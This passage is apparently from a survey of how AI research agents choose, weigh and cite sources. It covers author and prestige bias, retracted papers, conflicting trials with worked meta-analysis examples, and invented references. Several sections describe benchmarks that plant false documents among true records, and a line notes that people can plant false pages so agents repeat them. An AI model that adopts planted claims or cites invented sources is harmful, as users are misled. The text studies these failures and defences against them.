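Jiangen He tested the effect of author gender with a design much like that of Jinadu and colleagues. He took 660 articles from 22 fields, each with a pool of papers it cited, and replaced the author names on the cited papers with invented ones that were clearly male or clearly female. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then picked the ten most relevant papers from pools of 20 to 48. Every paper appeared under both kinds of name during the experiment, and the models' randomness settings were at their minimum.

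GPT-4o favoured male names whenever the pool had unequal numbers of male and female names. Across all fields, it chose papers up to about 9% more often under male names than under female ones. The two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority, by roughly 4% in Sonnet's case. When the pool was half male and half female, no model showed a significant preference. An instruction to treat all authors neutrally reduced these preferences only a little.

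Tian and colleagues found no significant skew by gender, race or country when they asked models to name 50 important scholars in each area. The models named a slightly higher share of scholars from developing countries than the expert list did, but the difference could be chance. These null results deserve some caution because the lists were short and methods for guessing race from names disagreed with each other. Men also dominate the expert list, so matching it doesn't show neutrality. And the researchers compared lists instead of changing one detail at a time, so they couldn't isolate the effect of an author's country.

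An agent could also favor papers from certain countries because it relies on open-access papers. Weidener and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers in high-income countries write about 80% of the articles for which authors pay an open-access fee.

### Is prestige a bias or a reasonable signal?

Jinadu and colleagues call the effect a bias because the user asked for the paper that best addressed the question, but the model's pick changed for another, undisclosed reason. They add that the effect would not be a bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

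There is a good case that considering a paper's credentials is reasonable. Readers can learn little from an abstract about how carefully the researchers worked, but they can learn something from the fact that a venue has strict peer review. A doctor with two similar abstracts on drug X, one from a leading medical journal and one from an unknown journal, would be sensible to start with the paper from the leading journal. The experiment also gave the models false credentials, which would mislead anyone who uses credentials to judge quality. A changed pick therefore shows that the model uses credentials, but not that using them is a mistake. To show that, the researchers would have needed experts to judge which papers were better, and they did not collect such judgments.

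Citation counts depend on a paper's age and the size of its field as well as its quality. A sound trial published last month may have no citations yet. Papers that are already famous also attract more citations, a pattern that the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968. If many agents select papers by citations, their reports could strengthen this pattern. Prestige can also be abused to make a false document more convincing.

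Whether the agent should favor papers with strong credentials depends on how much those credentials add to what it can learn by reading. They are most useful when it has only a title and an abstract, and they should matter much less once it has the full paper and can check the number of patients or the choice of control group. Some preference for well-regarded papers seems harmless and often helpful in a short list of background reading, but it isn't appropriate in a review that is supposed to cover all the evidence. If the five trials that found no effect of drug X appeared in minor journals, as disappointing results may well do, a preference for prestige would make the drug look better than it is.

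Human experts aren't a neutral standard either. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that people often cite authors close to them in the co-author network, especially to support a claim, whereas models cite more distant ones. A model's selection can therefore be broader than a human's in this respect, even if it is narrower in another.

### Comparing an agent's list with an expert list

A simple comparison of citation counts can exaggerate popularity bias, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some topics attract more of them than others. The remedy is to compare each of the agent's papers with expert-listed papers on the same topic from the same year. Here is an invented example for a single topic:

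| Year | Citations of the agent's papers | Citations of the expert-listed papers | Median of the expert-listed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900, 700 | 1,000, 800, 450 | 800 |
| 2020 | 400 | 300, 200, 100 | 200 |
| 2024 | 60 | 40, 30, 20 | 30 |

The agent's four papers have a median of 550 citations. If the median for the whole field is 75, the agent appears to favour papers with more than seven times the median number of citations. The nine expert-listed papers have a median of 200, so the agent's median is 2.75 times theirs.

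Matching by year compares each of the agent's papers with the expert median for its own year. The ratios are 900/800 = 1.125, 700/800 = 0.875, 400/200 = 2 and 60/30 = 2. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 1.4. So the agent's papers are about 40% more popular than the experts', rather than seven times as popular. Most of the apparent bias came from the field-wide baseline and the age of the papers. With only four papers, the 1.4 could easily be chance, so a real test would need many questions.

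The same calculation can show whether the bias comes from the search or from the agent's choice among the results. If the search returned 30 papers with a matched ratio of 1.3, the results were already skewed, and the agent's selection added only a factor of 1.4/1.3, or about 1.08. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes a related distinction between what the available evidence supports and what the agent's way of searching changed.

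If the experts chose the papers on their list by citation count, as Tian and colleagues partly did, comparing the agent's papers with that list will hide popularity bias. The included studies of a systematic review make a better list, because the reviewers chose them by fixed criteria. The agent's papers may overlap very little with either list. In the TaxoBench test by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 30% of even the most precise agent's papers were on the surveys' reference lists. The rest can still be compared by matching papers on topic and year, which works equally well for studying open-access status or venue.

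### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn after publication, often because of error or fraud. Journals can also retract a paper because it was published twice, so its findings aren't always false. A review should still not present a retracted finding without a warning.

Models working from memory mostly fail to recognise retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them, Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models often answered that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, which suggests they had only scanned the abstract. False alarms were rare, at about one in a thousand.

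*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of a set of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, a collection of scholarly texts for training models.

In 2025, AI search tools often used retracted papers without saying so, although they could have avoided much of this. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five of the papers.

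Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and five recent cases. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not do this for any article. When asked about a topic without the paper being named, each tool included between two and eight of the 15 articles without a warning.

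The scoring was strict, and phrases such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. When the researchers repeated a question, the rating changed in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and in 25% for Consensus. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers, so a preference for highly cited work would not have screened them out.

An agent may use few retracted papers because it filters them out or because it searches poorly. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may not reflect caution about retractions.

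Asking a model to judge a paper's quality cannot replace checking whether the paper has been retracted or flagged for concerns. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports an earlier experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or other problems.

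Looking up a paper's retraction status works well for older retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* took a random sample of 400 papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier. The free catalogue OpenAlex contained 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. New retractions are harder to identify, because publishers label them in different ways and no database is complete. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it already removed papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted, yet it had used five of the 21 in the June test.

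Retracted papers can reach an agent without going through the catalogue. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay points to PDFs that users upload themselves. A copy downloaded before the retraction carries no notice. An agent can also pick up a retracted result from a later paper that relies on it. In the sample of 400, other works cited 53% of the retracted papers a year or more after the retraction, so human authors miss these notices too.

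*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well a system handles retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

A report with 50 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.96 even if those two papers are the largest trials in the review. The score doesn't count citations that openly discuss the retraction. *Dead Science Walking* cautions that a high score means little on most topics and is more informative on contested or fraud-prone ones, where retracted papers are concentrated.

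### Preprints, predatory journals and the open web

It is much less clear how often agents rely on other weak sources, such as predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish their papers without the quality checks they promise. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) studies how often people cite these journals by looking up the venues cited in preprints from 2025 on published lists of predatory journals. Its method would also work on agents' reports. The result depends on the list, so a single percentage can mislead. Journal names can also mislead, so the study checked serial numbers where it could. A match shows only that someone cited the journal, perhaps to criticise it.

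Preprints are harder to judge, because many are early versions of papers that later pass peer review. On Jinadu and colleagues' prestige scale, preprints get the lowest venue score, 0.15, while the best conferences get 1.0. If models treat venues similarly, they may choose a worse journal paper over the preprint of a good one. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same paper once as a preprint and once as a published article. Preprints also complicate retractions, because the preprint of a retracted paper may stay up on another website without a retraction notice.

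Jinadu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that models had hidden preferences for particular sources when choosing among news items, products and papers. A count of how often agents cite news sites and forums would have to consider what each source is cited for. A patients' forum can show which side effects people complain about when they take drug X, but not how common those side effects are.

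## What agents do when sources disagree

Suppose the agent has found and opened all twelve trials of drug X. Seven report that the drug lowers blood pressure and five report no effect, so the agent has to decide what to tell the doctor about the disagreement.

### Kinds of conflict

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for deciding whether an agent's sources conflict. Under these instructions, sources conflict if they contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different numbers or take opposing positions. Extra detail in one source doesn't count as a conflict, and neither does different wording for the same fact.

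How a good report handles a real conflict between sources depends on the cause. One source may be out of date. If a 2015 guideline recommends 40 mg of drug X and the 2025 edition recommends 20 mg, the report should give the newer dose and its date, and mention the older one only if readers are likely to come across it.

A source may also contain a plain error. Suppose the fall in blood pressure is given as 19 points in a paper's abstract but 9 in its results table. The report should use the table's number and point out the discrepancy. Writing "9 to 19 points" would make a typing mistake look like scientific uncertainty.

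Two trials can disagree because they studied different people or used different methods. For example, drug X might lower blood pressure in people under 50 and do nothing in people over 70. Both trials would then be right, and the report should give each result with its age group. But an agent could explain away any disagreement this way, because no two trials are identical. Unless a trial compared the age groups directly, the report should present age only as a possible explanation.

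Finally, the sources may reflect a real scientific dispute, in which careful trials of similar patients give different answers or experts interpret the same results differently. The agent should then describe each position and its evidence, say which has more support, and leave the question open if the evidence doesn't settle it.

An agent often needs the full text to tell these cases apart. Even then, it can hide the conflict by blending the sources into a single conclusion or by picking one without mentioning the others. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about companies and markets that often required reconciling several sources. Two annotators sorted 500 failed answers by cause. Among the four best models, "silent source choice" accounted for 18% of the failures, more than the 14% in which the model hadn't found the right source.

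Fact-checking software that can only mark a statement as right or wrong also has trouble when sources disagree. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, adds a third label, "conflict", for statements that some evidence supports and other evidence contradicts.

### Counting trials and weighing them

The simplest way to summarise conflicting trials is to count them. Consider three invented trials that compare drug X with placebo:

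| Trial | Patients | Extra fall in blood pressure with drug X | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 points | 8 | 0.125 |
| B | 50 | 7 points | 8 | 0.125 |
| C | 800 | 0.2 points | 0.5 | 2 |

The differences found in trials A and B, but not in trial C, are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences that large. An agent that counts votes would write that two of three trials found a benefit. The plain average of the three results is about 5 points.

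But trial C has eight times as many patients as the other two together. The variance in the table measures how much a trial's result would change by chance if researchers repeated it, and it shrinks as the number of patients grows. Meta-analysis therefore usually weights each trial by 1 divided by its variance, which gives trial C 89% of the total weight:

pooled effect = (0.125 × 8 + 0.125 × 7 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.125 + 0.125 + 2) ≈ 1.0

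The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 ± 1.96 ÷ √2.25, or from −0.3 to 2.3 points. A vote count favours the drug two to one, but the pooled estimate is an effect of about one point that could be zero.

This calculation assumes that all three trials measure the same true effect, which looks doubtful because chance alone would seldom make them differ this much. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial by adding an estimate of that variation to each trial's variance. The standard formula gives an estimate of 21.6, which is large enough to make the trials' weights similar (30%, 30% and 40%). The pooled effect rises to 4.6 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 10.4.

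Two accepted methods give 1.0 and 4.6 for the same trials. An agent that reports only one of these numbers leaves out the most useful finding, that the small trials and the large one disagree. The small trials may have used a higher dose, or other small trials with disappointing results may never have been published.

Counting how many sources support each side has some legitimate uses. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* counts votes this way in its own synthesis, but only to suggest hypotheses. Counting is especially misleading when several of the sources are reviews that repeat the result of one original trial.

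A language model can leave the arithmetic to other software. In *AutoSynthesis*, agents work within a statistical program that computes and pools the effects, and users can inspect why the system included or excluded a study. Pooling can also give more weight to trials whose patients resemble the people the question is about, as *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026) does. In an analysis of side effects of the cancer drug olaparib, this lowered the pooled risk ratio from 2.18 to 1.97.

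### Study design and risk of bias

A large trial can be precise and still wrong, for instance if many patients dropped out. Cochrane reviewers therefore rate how certain a body of evidence is with a system named GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment, start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems in five areas:

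- risk of bias, such as patients knowing which pill they took
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, such as trials in younger patients when the question is about older ones
- imprecision, meaning a wide interval
- reporting bias, meaning that some results probably never appeared

The rating for the three invented trials would start at high and might drop to moderate for inconsistency. If a third of the patients in trial C had dropped out, reviewers would probably lower it again to low, because trial C has most of the weight. The same dropout rate in trial A would matter much less.

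The rating should affect how the agent words its conclusion. A common convention is to state high-certainty findings plainly and to use "probably" for moderate certainty, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. If the evidence is low-certainty, the agent should tell the doctor that drug X may have little or no effect on blood pressure.

### Tests against Cochrane reviews

Cochrane reviewers weigh conflicting studies by hand, so researchers can compare a model's conclusions with theirs. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the studies behind each conclusion, so they didn't have to search. For each question, a model chose whether the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or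 the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4%.

The models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, usually giving a more definite answer. Accuracy also depended on what share of the studies supported the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. Telling the models to consider study design and grade the evidence made little difference.

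The gap between 92% and 41% probably overstates the problem. DeepSeek V3 itself classified which answer each study supported, so questions with misclassified studies would tend to fall into the low-agreement group. A single trial will also seldom conclude "uncertain", because that is a judgment about a whole body of evidence. And the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, so the text they were given often left out the flaws that had worried the reviewers.

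Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task, in which agents also had to find the evidence. Their software hid the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them. They split each conclusion into single facts and checked these against the review. An agent's precision was the share of its facts that the review supported, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicted. If the review supports five of ten facts and contradicts two, precision is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Recall was the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion covered.

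The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1 on a combination of the two measures. Consumer tools that could open the Cochrane reviews, including Google's AI Overview, scored between 0.361 and 0.522. A true fact that the review doesn't mention lowers the score, so these scores don't mean that most of what the systems wrote was false. The labels are also debatable, since two medical doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them.

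The most recent test, *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), examines how agents express certainty. It gave four open-weight agents 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents searched two medical databases and read abstracts. When they could find the review itself, they scored 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1 and rarely got the direction of the effect wrong.

The agents' most frequent error was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, which happened in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent. The wording was too strong in 78% of those answers. In nearly all of them, the agent had named an acceptable certainty level and then written a conclusion that didn't match it. An agent might rate the evidence as low-certainty and still write that a treatment "makes little or no difference" instead of "may make little or no difference". Such errors occurred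 in 48% of runs on low-certainty questions but only 10% on high-certainty ones, where a plain statement is correct.

When Gumus hid the reviews, scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs ended without an answer. In a sample of 17 failed answers from these runs, ten understated the certainty of the evidence and two overstated it. Polzak and colleagues found overconfidence instead, but Gumus's sample is small and consists mostly of the lowest-scoring answers. Gumus wrote the scoring rules and a language model applied them. Physicians had not yet checked the rules or the model's scoring.

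When the agent had read the review, 2.3% of its answers failed, compared with 29.8% when it never found the review. An agent is therefore often right to rely on a good summary, but relying on summaries makes it vulnerable to errors in them.

### DRNoise: one false document among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests agents on 100 questions about invented business records. In one question, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer, Brindle Components, isn't in any single document, so the agent has to combine a list of suppliers with certificate dates and delivery times. It can also reach the same answer through a separate set of records from accounts and gate logs.

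The researchers then add one document, a short trade-publication review that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication. All the original records stay in the collection and contradict the review.

To measure the effect, let C be the questions an agent answers correctly without the false document, and D the questions on which it gives the false document's answer once that document is present. Then:

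conditional deference = number of questions in both C and D ÷ number of questions in C

This measure excludes both questions the agent couldn't answer anyway and new errors unrelated to the false document. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
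| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding the false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, but its accuracy was already low. The drop isn't limited to one agent program or search method. In a different agent, MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 answered only 23 questions correctly before the false document was added, and it switched to the false answer on all 23.

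### Why GPT-5.4 accepted the false answer

In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 retrieved both that document and at least one true record. But it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete trail of records in 16% of runs, down from 45%.

Missing records can't explain every error. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly in this run although it retrieved a complete trail for only 45, so it could often answer correctly without one. It had also retrieved a complete trail for ten of the 68 questions on which it switched to the false answer.

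The researchers also varied the test in several ways. These results come from single runs, so the starting point is 12 correct answers rather than the average of 15.7.

| Version of the test with the false document | Correct answers out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instructions that separate summaries from records (two versions) | 67 and 64 | 19.8% and 21.0% |
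| One true trail replaced by a report that states the right answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied, with no need to search | 91 | 8.0% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |

GPT-5.4 could work out most of the answers, since it got 91 right when given all the records. Its main weakness was that it stopped looking once it found something that resembled an answer. The more specific instructions worked far better than the general one, but they also told the model what kind of document to distrust, which a real user wouldn't know.

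A formula in the paper shows how an agent can be good at checking and still fail often. Suppose that disproving the false document takes m more searches, and that before each one the agent stops with probability s and accepts the false answer. It avoids the error only if it never stops early, so:

probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 30% chance of stopping before each of four searches, it gives the false answer 76% of the time, even though it would always be right if it completed all four. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't use up the budget it has.

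### Do business records resemble scientific papers?

The same situation can arise in science. A press release might state that drug X works, while the results tables of several papers contain evidence against it. An agent that reads only the press release makes the same mistake that GPT-5.4 made with the trade review.

In other ways the test is harsher than a literature review. Scientific papers usually state their findings directly, and the abstract of a trial that found no effect will normally say so. The version of DRNoise that includes a report stating the right answer is closer to this, and its conditional deference was 36% instead of 84%. Models' training data also includes a great deal about common drugs but nothing about invented suppliers. That training might protect models from a false claim, or lead them to reject a true new finding.

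Scientific questions are also harder because one trial rarely disproves another, whereas a single late delivery proves that a supplier didn't deliver everything on time. The agent has to weigh the trials, which DRNoise doesn't test.

The instructions that worked best in DRNoise could do harm in medicine. They helped because the false document was always a summary and the true documents never were. A Cochrane review is also a summary, but it is usually a better guide than the few abstracts an agent would read in its place. DRNoise is good evidence that agents tend to stop too early when they find a direct answer, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how often agents would get a scientific question wrong.

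### False conclusions in long reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, used questions about the real world and false documents that looked more like ordinary sources. They took 100 research tasks, invented a false conclusion for each, and had a model write documents supporting it. These were papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, attributed to institutions with high, medium or low authority. Zhu and colleagues added them to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

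No report reached the false conclusion when the agents had no false documents, but 54.7% did when they had one. The 0% baseline is not very informative, because each conclusion was a specific invention that an agent was unlikely to reach by itself. The 54.7% is still striking, because Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three used for these reports, all judged misleading. The models could spot the problem when asked to check a document, but often missed it when the document was one of many sources for a report.

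Adding more documents did little to increase the rate at which agents adopted the false conclusion, which peaked at 61.0% with three. A document's position in the search results also had little effect. Timing had a large effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in about 40% of reports when they saw the document before starting their research, 44% when they saw it midway, and 85.5% when they saw it just before writing the report. Further research apparently gave them some chance to correct the error.

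Documents in the style of a scientific paper also succeeded more often than social media posts (61.0% vs. 37.5%), as did documents from high-authority institutions compared with low-authority ones (61.0% vs. 46.2%). This fits models' preference for prestigious papers when selecting sources. It only partly fits the results of DRNoise, where a forum post was less convincing than a trade review, but an official audit report was no more convincing than the review.

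Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted 27% of the false conclusions when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate fell to 8% when the three documents were from low-authority institutions. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which an agent may trust more than a web page.

Two defences helped somewhat. In DeerFlow, the rate without any defence was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. Prompting the agent to treat information as unverified until it found independent support reduced the rate to between 37% and 57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both reduced it to 15% in the best case, but with one model this did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false document again and treat it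 as confirmation.

People can also plant false pages on purpose so that agents will find and repeat them.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

In a real dispute there may be no false document to reject, and the agent has to present both sides. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested this in *DeepTRACE* (August 2025) with 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contested positions. Many of the questions lean one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labelled each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against.

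| System | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Deep research modes were not consistently more balanced than ordinary AI search. Perplexity's rate of one-sided answers fell from 83.4% in its search mode to 63.1% in deep research, while Microsoft's rose from 48.7% to 94.8%. The deep research answers were more cautious in tone. Perplexity's search mode had given one-sided and very confident answers to 81.6% of the questions. The audit also lists a second You.com agent, ARI, with no one-sided answers, but it gives no confidence result for ARI, so the data may be incomplete.

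These rates are hard to interpret because someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for one side of the argument, and a one-sided answer partly follows that request. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues point out the danger of answering this way. When they framed the same debate in opposite ways, GPT-5 gave opposite one-sided answers, so two people with opposing views could each get a cited report that confirms what they already thought.

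The measure is also crude, because a single sentence for the other side makes an answer count as balanced, however weak the argument in it. Balance can also mislead readers, for example if an answer gives equal space to twenty good trials that find a drug works and one poor trial that finds it doesn't. The audit doesn't check whether an answer reflects the strength of the evidence, which GRADE is designed to rate.

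Readers who follow the links to judge a dispute may find that a cited source doesn't support the statement. Across the systems, about 40% to 80% of citations supported their statements, with GPT-5 deep research near the top at 79.1%. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators, so small differences between systems mean little.

### Finding and reporting criticism

An agent can only report a dispute if it notices one. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, an early system that compared claims from scientific papers with passages from the literature to find contradictions. Human annotators who assessed such pairs had to judge only whether the passage contradicted the claim, not whether either was true or the research was good. They had to use the text in front of them without looking up the papers. This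 makes the judgments consistent, but a contradiction could disappear once someone reads that one study used mice and the other used people. After detecting a contradiction, the agent therefore still has to work out what kind of conflict it has found.

A model that notices a disagreement may still tone it down. Liu, Chen and colleagues had models write new citation sentences to fill gaps in published papers, then compared each sentence with the original. When the human author had criticised or contrasted a work, the model's sentence did the same in only 35% to 51% of cases and expressed support instead in 12.5% to 31%. Models turned support into criticism much less often, in 4% to 8% of cases.

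Part of this difference may come from the design, which gave the models only the paper's title, the section heading and one sentence on either side of the gap. A human author knows the whole argument before criticising a method, but the models had to infer from this limited context that criticism should come next. A neutral or friendly sentence is a safe choice when the context is unclear. But missing information alone should produce errors in both directions, and the models leaned towards support. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed the result, so better access to papers probably won't solve the problem.

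It is less clear whether published papers written with AI assistance are less critical of earlier work. Researchers who write with AI choose many of the citations themselves and can rewrite the model's sentences, and the experiment covered only papers on language technology. A more direct test would compare the share of critical citations in the same researchers' papers before and after they began to write with AI.

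## References and links that do not exist

An agent that has read all twelve trials of drug X can still cite a thirteenth trial that does not exist. It can also give the wrong authors for a real trial or link to a web page that never existed.

### How a model invents a reference

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example of a reference blended from several real papers. When asked for recent papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 named a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, an issue and page numbers. The article does not exist, but two of the surnames belong to real marketing researchers, the journal is real, and a real paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV".

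Niimi had GPT-4.1 name five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without a search tool, and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no paper. The prompt required five papers per topic with no explanation, which left little room for the model to indicate that it couldn't name five real ones.

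GPT-4.1 was more accurate about papers with many citations. Among the real papers, the similarity between the model's version of a reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi attributes this to the details of a famous paper appearing many times in the training text. Titles and first authors appear most widely, and the model got these right at lower citation counts than it did co-authors and journals. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count, perhaps because the model picks a year when the topic was popular.

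GPT-4.1 can get references wrong even for famous papers. Niimi estimates that recall becomes nearly perfect at about 1,200 citations, but the model gave the wrong year, journal and last author for a paper with 12,218. The average score implies that only about a quarter of the references were fully correct even in the more cited half of the sample. The model can also confuse famous papers with each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a Goodfellow paper subtitled "A Review and New Perspectives", but neither paper has that subtitle.

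A model can complete a web address in the same way, because the addresses on a site tend to follow a pattern. An agent that has opened one trial of drug X on a journal's website might write the address of another by changing the article number. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that agents blend parts of the addresses they have retrieved, but couldn't look inside the commercial systems to check. Software that copies each address from the search results would prevent this, much like the passage identifiers that Tay describes.

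### Inventions, wrong details and stale links

When a reader can't find a cited source, the agent may have invented it, the reference may have a wrong detail that makes a real source hard to find, or the source may be a page that has since disappeared. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* calls a reference inaccurate if a checker can identify the original publication but some detail is wrong, and hallucinated if the checker finds no matching publication.

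The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references on orthopaedic treatments and found that the model had fabricated 7.13% of them, but only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The error rate is therefore about 7% if only fabricated references count, or 51% if any mistake does.

A failed search also doesn't prove a paper never existed. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* counted every article its reviewers couldn't retrieve as fabricated. By that rule, 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references were fabricated, and none of the 47 from OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, were. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found no fabricated references from OpenEvidence, but found some from every other AI tool it tested.

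*Deep Research Agents*, a viewpoint article by Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026), reports that 47% to 50% of the references from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and Perplexity's agent had fake authors or titles. For OpenAI's agent, about 95% of references were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct. These figures come from a 2025 study by Keplinger, Frashure, Duran and Hu, who had five agents write a dermatology literature review, so they cover only one specialty and agents from 2025. A real paper cited with invented authors would count as fake, so the share of cited papers that don't exist may be lower than 47% to 50%. Wong and colleagues write that the latest models have "largely solved" the problem of blatantly fabricated references.

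That may be too optimistic for models working from memory. In GhostCite, a 2026 benchmark that Rao and colleagues cite, 13 models had hallucination rates between 14% and 95%. Rao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Studies define hallucination too differently for these numbers to show a trend.

### Dead links in ten systems

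Agents that search the web have less reason to invent sources, but some still produce many links that don't work. Rao and colleagues checked the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were search-augmented models, which answer a question directly using a web search.

| System | Links | Dead | Judged fabricated | Stale |
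|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with search (two models) | 4,042 | 5.4% to 5.9% | 4.6% to 4.8% | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families (four models) | 1,421 | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with search | 2,376 | 7.8% to 8.5% | 3.0% to 3.2% | 4.8% to 5.2% |

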